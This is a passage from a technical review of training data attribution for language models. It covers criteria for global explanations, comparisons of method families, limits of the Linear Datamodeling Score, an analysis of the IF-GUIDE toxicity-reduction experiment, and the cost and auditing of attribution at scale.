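1. The explanation states which change to the data it concerns, and which model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that deleting data, changing its weight and replacing it with other text are different changes, so an estimate for one does not settle the others. The model could be the deployed one or the average over new training runs. To test this condition, give the claim to a second team and ask them to design an experiment that would check it. The claim passes if they design the experiment the developer had in mind.

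2. The effects are larger than retraining noise. This condition comes from Nguyen, Seo and Oh's work on unstable attributions. The developer trains several models with the posts, several without them, and several without random text of the same length. Suppose deleting the posts lowers the rate of doses without a warning from 12% to 4%, and the rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. With five runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is $3\sqrt{2/5}$, or 1.9 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors. That is a pass if deleting random text has no similar effect.

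3. The predictions agree with retraining on changes to the data that the developer did not use to make them. Ilyas and colleagues tested datamodels this way. The developer could predict the rate after deleting a third of the posts, deleting all of them, and doubling them, and then train the models. A pass requires the right size of change as well as the right order.

4. The predictions hold for groups of related documents. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this for summed influence, and Heo and colleagues for a version that includes interactions. The test should include near-duplicates, for which adding up single effects works worst. A pass would be an error no larger for related documents than for the same number of random ones.

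5. The explanation reports how much of the model's behaviour it covers. Wang and colleagues' clusters of mistakes and Ilyas and colleagues' components allow such a figure, though neither paper makes it a requirement. One could draw 200 replies at random from real use and count those the explanation accounts for, confirming a sample by retraining. If it accounts for 120, its coverage is 60%, give or take 7 points. There is no natural pass mark, but rare and dangerous behaviours need a separate figure because they hardly affect the total.

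6. The explanation includes a readable statement that predicts new cases. This follows from Jacovi and colleagues' argument that further observations should not contradict what a reader took from an explanation. If the posts matter because they give doses without warnings, then adding warnings to them and retraining should change the chatbot's replies. People who have read the statement should also predict its replies to new questions better than people who have not.

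7. Someone can afford to produce and check the explanation with the data available to them. Matlin and colleagues want researchers to count the cost of finding an explanation as well as the cost of using it. A pass would be a better result than simpler methods achieve with the same total compute.

These tests can fail even when the explanation is true. Sindlinger and colleagues could split a corpus by property only because they chose properties that appear in particular sentences and that a filter can detect. But a model may also acquire a property by combining many texts that each lack it, and no filter could then isolate the data responsible.

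### How far each family of methods gets

The table summarises the evidence for six families. "Untested" marks cells for which there appears to be no published test.

| Family | States the change and the model | Exceeds noise | Unseen changes | Related groups | Coverage | Readable and predictive | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Yes | Yes, for large groups | Yes, on small images | Partly | Measured | Partly | Up to hundreds of thousands of runs |
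| Influence functions | Partly | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Measured for mistakes | Untested | Feasible at 8 billion parameters |
| Unrolling | Yes | Yes, for one seed or an average | Yes, for small changes | Untested | Untested | Untested | High for many queries |
| Models of interactions | Yes | Untested | Yes, in small tests | Partly | Untested | Untested | Moderate, or hundreds of runs |
| Concept-based scores | Partly | Untested | Partly | Partly | Untested | Partly | Low to high |
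| Text or embedding similarity | No | Untested | Weak | Untested | Untested | Readable, but prediction untested | Low |

No family passes every test, and the gaps are widest for coverage and readable statements, which matter most for a global explanation.

Datamodels come closest to producing readable statements that predict new cases. In the best example, Shah and colleagues guessed a feature, spider webs, from the scores and then confirmed it with a test. But the test covered a difference between two training algorithms, and nobody has combined such statements into an account of a whole model.

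Among the concept-based methods, Chen, Luo and Pan's test on induction heads is a partial pass, because new text with the patterns they had described strengthened the heads. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) aims for a more readable result. It fits a simple linear rule that relates a few internal features of a language model to its tendency to refuse requests, then estimates how each fine-tuning example changes the rule. A reader could learn that an example made the model more likely to refuse when a certain feature is active. But these estimates explain the model only to the extent that the rule predicts its refusals.

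One can also test groups without an estimator. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026), which studies datasets for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, trains a separate copy of the same base model on each source of data and compares which problems the base model and the copy can solve. This directly measures the effect of a whole source, but only when it is added alone. Two sources that taught the same skill would both look valuable, although a developer who already had one would gain nothing from the other. Neither source would appear to teach a skill that required both.

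The main danger with similarity search is that its results look convincing. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares attribution methods for image generators. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method ranked skateboarding scenes at the top, including general-purpose image encoders that use no information about the generator. But these encoders did relatively poorly on a test that removed the selected images and measured the effect on the generator.

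Even when attribution methods agree, they still need to be tested by retraining. Schoenegger and Roth found that methods using the same kind of information, such as gradients, represent documents in similar ways, so these methods may share the same errors.

### Why a high Linear Datamodeling Score is not enough

The LDS is the most common evidence that an estimator agrees with retraining, but it leaves out much of what a global explanation needs.

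The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random subsets, which almost never omit a whole group of related documents. Suppose that 100 documents in the corpus state a fact, and any ten of them are enough for a model to learn it. A random half of the corpus contains between 40 and 60 of them about 96% of the time, so in practice every retrained model learns the fact. Deleting all 100 would remove it, but the LDS does not test that. An estimator could therefore give all 100 documents a score of zero without lowering its LDS.

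The LDS also cannot distinguish some explanations that make different predictions. Heidari and colleagues note that a behaviour can depend on the data in different ways that give single examples the same scores, and therefore the same additive predictions. For example, each document in a redundant pair (either is enough) or a dependent pair (both are needed) can have a score of 1/2. Adding up the scores predicts 0 with neither document, 0.5 with one and 1 with both. If the four combinations of documents are equally common, the rank correlation between prediction and behaviour is high for both pairs, at 0.82, even though deleting one document would remove the behaviour only for the dependent pair.

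A high LDS is no evidence for the wording of an explanation, because the calculation uses only the scores. If one developer described a list of influential images as "animals of the cat family" and another described the same list as "striped animals", the LDS would be the same.

The LDS also depends on how much of the training set is scored. Kreer and colleagues computed attribution scores for only part of the CIFAR-10 training set and drew the random subsets from that part. Every method they tested had a higher LDS when the part was smaller, so a high LDS on a small set of images may not carry over to the full dataset.

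Using few subsets also biases the score. If the true rank correlation is 0.5 and both quantities are normally distributed, then ten subsets give 0.46 on average, and averaging over more queries does not remove the shortfall. Vary and colleagues correct for it by combining the measured Spearman correlation $\hat\rho$ over $M$ subsets with Kendall's rank correlation $\hat\tau$:

$$\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho - 3\,\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

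On CIFAR-10, estimates of the LDS from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as those from 96 without it. The correction means that measuring the LDS takes less compute, but it does not widen what the LDS tests.

Other tests cover some of the gaps. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* describes a brittleness test, which counts how many of the most influential examples one must remove to flip a prediction. Because it removes chosen examples, it tests the kind of group that would appear in an explanation. However, the amount removed has to be the same for every method. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, the proposed method's score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.784 with 1% of the data removed to 0.938 with 5% removed.

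*quanda*, a software toolkit (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024), groups the available tests into three kinds. Some compare attribution scores with the results of retraining, some measure how useful the scores are for a task such as choosing data, and some check for properties that scores ought to have, such as depending on the model's weights. That last check would rule out BM25 as an attribution method, since it returns the same documents for a query whatever the weights are. None of these tests evaluates the words a person would use to explain the scores.

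### Five claims and the evidence for each

Matlin and colleagues address the wording directly. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiments, and its subject is how developers should choose data for pretraining. It separates five questions that people tend to run together when they talk about attribution:

| Question | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
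| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the data, looking for patterns of wording and structure, and considering rival explanations | Whether the model depended on the pattern |
| Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes? | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in making them | Whether a forecast of attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
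| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and measures side effects | Whether the reason for the change was right, and whether it would work elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to use next |

Researchers don't have to take these steps in order. A developer can delete the forum posts and see the unsafe replies disappear without knowing why. That result would support the deletion, but it would not confirm that the missing warnings caused the unsafe replies, because the posts also share a chatty tone and a question-and-answer format.

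How much a text contributed to a model's past training can differ from how useful it would be in future training. Text that taught a model to add may be of little use once the model can add, while harder text that did nothing early in training may become useful later. A correct account of how a model came to behave as it does therefore does not show how to train the next one.

Matlin and colleagues propose a strict test of whether attribution is worth the compute it uses. Researchers would compute attribution scores on one body of text, find a property that the helpful data share, and turn it into a filter that needs no further attribution. They would then compare this filter with simpler ones by using each to choose training data from a second body of text. The compute spent on attribution would be matched by extra training or tuning for the simpler filters. In the illustrative version,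 the models have up to a billion parameters and each condition has at least three seeds. The attribution-based filter succeeds if it improves the target skill significantly without lowering accuracy on other tasks by more than about half a percentage point.

This is a good test of usefulness, but an explanation could fail it and still be true. A classifier might find equally good data with less compute even if the attribution had correctly identified why the data helped. Matlin and colleagues also warn that a failure could come from inaccurate scores rather than a wrong hypothesis, and suggest retraining small models to find out which. They focus on choosing data for particular skills, so none of the five questions is about how much of the model an explanation covers.

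### A test case: toxic language

Matlin and colleagues' main example is an experiment in *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) on why language models produce toxic text. The experiment started with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained on a billion tokens of web pages. Coalson and colleagues took thousands of toxic continuations from a standard set of prompts, averaged their gradients, and used EK-FAC to score every training document for its influence on those continuations. They then deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

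Deletion worked badly. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them lowered it by 33%, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%, and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%. (Deleting half the data at random would probably also have made the model less fluent.)

The top documents were full of common words and punctuation that had nothing to do with toxicity, and a long document with one toxic sentence received a single score. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ of harmless continuations from the average gradient $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ of toxic ones, and scored each token $x_{ij}$ of document $i$ separately:

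$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x_{ij};\theta)$$

The published formula omits the minus sign needed for toxic tokens to score positively. They kept tokens in the top 1% of scores, prioritised documents with many of them, and included one neighbouring token on each side of each one. They stopped selecting at 20 million tokens, or 2% of the data.

They trained new models with a penalty for assigning these tokens a high probability, rather than deleting the tokens from the data. To measure toxicity, they generated 25 continuations of each prompt and scored them with a classifier. In the 160-million-parameter model, the average score of the most toxic continuation fell from 0.557 to 0.101, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 56% to 5%. Across four models with up to about a billion parameters, the average score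 fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 and the share of prompts by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4.

Matlin and colleagues report a 4- to 10-fold reduction in explicit and implicit toxicity combined. On the same prompts, Coalson and colleagues' own figures show only a 2.1- to 2.8-fold reduction in implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes in polite language.

#### How much was due to the data

The penalty gives the selected tokens a weight of −1, where leaving them out would mean a weight of 0, so the model learns to avoid them. Coalson and colleagues also tried a weight of 0 on a 410-million-parameter model, so that the tokens remained in the text but the model did not learn to predict them:

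| Treatment | Average score of the most toxic continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 58% |
| Replacing documents that contain words on a banned list | 0.44 | 42% |
| Replacing documents that a classifier flags as toxic | 0.36 | 33% |
| Ignoring the selected tokens (weight 0) | 0.30 | 26% |
| Penalising the selected tokens (weight −1) | 0.14 | 9% |

Ignoring the tokens comes closest to the effect of removing them. It cut toxicity by about half, so much of the larger reduction came from the penalty. A test of the model's internal activations supports this. Coalson and colleagues found a direction associated with toxic prompts in the billion-parameter Pythia model. When they subtracted it from the activations of the penalised version, that model's toxicity rose to the maximum score on the scale. They infer that the penalised model had learned to suppress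 toxicity.

#### Which conditions it meets

The result is fairly strong evidence that the selected tokens matter as a group. The improvement over classifier-based filtering is smaller, and the two treatments also differ in what they do with the selected text, since one replaces documents and the other ignores tokens. A fairer comparison would penalise tokens chosen by a classifier. Matlin and colleagues similarly ask whether the method would beat a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute for the influence scores was included.

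Coalson and colleagues report one value per condition, with no spread across seeds. Noise is unlikely to explain a tenfold drop that recurs in several models, but it could explain some of the small differences from deleting documents. The change they tested is also much larger than the small change in weight that influence scores describe, and they used the scores to rank tokens rather than to predict how far toxicity would fall.

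There is some evidence that the selection transfers between models. Tokens chosen with the smallest model worked about as well for the larger models as tokens chosen with the larger models. All these models trained on the same text, so this does not show that the pattern would hold in another corpus. The method was also sensitive to its settings. In one comparison, including two neighbouring tokens on each side instead of one raised the average score of the most toxic continuation from 0.24 to 0.48, compared with 0.57 for the untreated model.

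The larger models lost more fluency. Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity rose by 29%, more than the increase from deleting half the documents in the first experiment, though Coalson and colleagues expect this loss to shrink with more training data.

The experiment mostly succeeded as a repair. It is not a global explanation, because it concerns one kind of behaviour and did not produce a readable statement about the data. A list of 20 million tokens is too long to read, and Coalson and colleagues did not test whether a description of the list would let someone find toxic influences in new text.

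### Where the conditions conflict

Averaging over training runs makes attributions more stable but less faithful to any one model. Where retraining noise is high, a method that perfectly explains a single model could look mediocre in a test of the average, and vice versa. Bareeva and colleagues' toolkit attributes the decisions of a single model, while the standard LDS compares predictions with averages over seeds. The developer therefore has to decide whether to explain one model or the average over training runs before choosing a test.

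The shorter an explanation is, the less it tends to cover. The toxicity experiment gives a rough measure of this tradeoff, because the list of banned words is a short, readable account of where toxicity comes from. Filtering by that list lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by about 15 percentage points, while ignoring the 20 million selected tokens lowered it by about 31, so the readable rule achieved roughly half the reduction. The treatments are not strictly comparable, but it seems sound in general to test a short explanation by turning it into a filter, training on the filtered data, and comparing the result with that of acting on the full set of scores.

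Longer lists also have drawbacks. When Coalson and colleagues raised the limit from 5 million to 25 million tokens, the average score of the most toxic continuation fell from 0.32 to 0.11, but at 25 million the model became noticeably less fluent. Probably no single length suits every purpose. An explanation could begin with a few statements and add detail for readers who need it, as long as it reports the coverage at each level.

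### Cost at scale

Coalson and colleagues report that scoring one billion tokens with Llama 3.2 1B takes 145 hours on an H100 processor. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take nearly 1.5 million hours, and a larger model would take longer. Using the 160-million-parameter model and faster arithmetic cuts the time for a billion tokens to 7.5 hours, but 10 trillion would still take 75,000 hours. Coalson and colleagues say the method is not yet practical for commercial models.

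Their task was also easier than explaining a model globally, because they could average all their toxic queries into one gradient. An attribution matrix keeps the behaviours separate. With 10 trillion tokens, 1,000 behaviours and two bytes per score, it would take up 20 petabytes. Scoring documents of 1,000 tokens each would reduce that to 20 terabytes, but such coarse scores failed in the toxicity experiment.

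Training a small model to imitate attribution scores can save compute. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) does this with a text encoder. One test involved finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations. LESS, a gradient method, took 4,801 seconds and had a ranking quality (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.659. The encoder took 126 seconds, plus 247 to set up, and scored 0.646. The same kind of encoder scored 0.544 without being trained to imitate the scores.

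The encoder learns to copy gradient similarity, which may predict the effect of retraining poorly. If the encoder's scores correlate at 0.9 with gradient similarity, and gradient similarity correlates at 0.5 with the true effects, the encoder's correlation with the true effects could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. Kachler and colleagues also report that performance drops significantly on data unlike the encoder's training data. This is a serious weakness in a global explanation, because the most important behaviour to explain may be one that nobody anticipated.

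*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with a tool for finding training text related to an output. Its developers considered influence functions intractable at their scale, so the tool converts the model's internal representation of an output into the format of a separate text-embedding model and retrieves the training passages with the most similar embeddings. They describe this as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". That description is fair, and users would need to see it next to the results, because they could easily mistake a list of similar passages for a list of causes.

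### Who can run the tests

Testing most of the conditions requires access to the training data and the ability to retrain the model. Many companies that release their models for download keep the training data secret for commercial, legal and privacy reasons. Outsiders can still test whether a readable statement predicts the model's replies and estimate how many replies an explanation is meant to cover, but they cannot check whether changing the data would have the stated effect.

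A developer could answer outsiders' attribution queries without publishing the data, for example by returning the names of sources instead of the documents. The outsiders would then have to trust the scores. An auditor could reduce the need for trust by choosing which groups of data to remove, adding random groups as controls, and recording the explanation's predictions before the developer retrains a smaller model. The auditor would still need evidence that the developer had actually removed the data, and that the smaller model's results hold for the deployed one.
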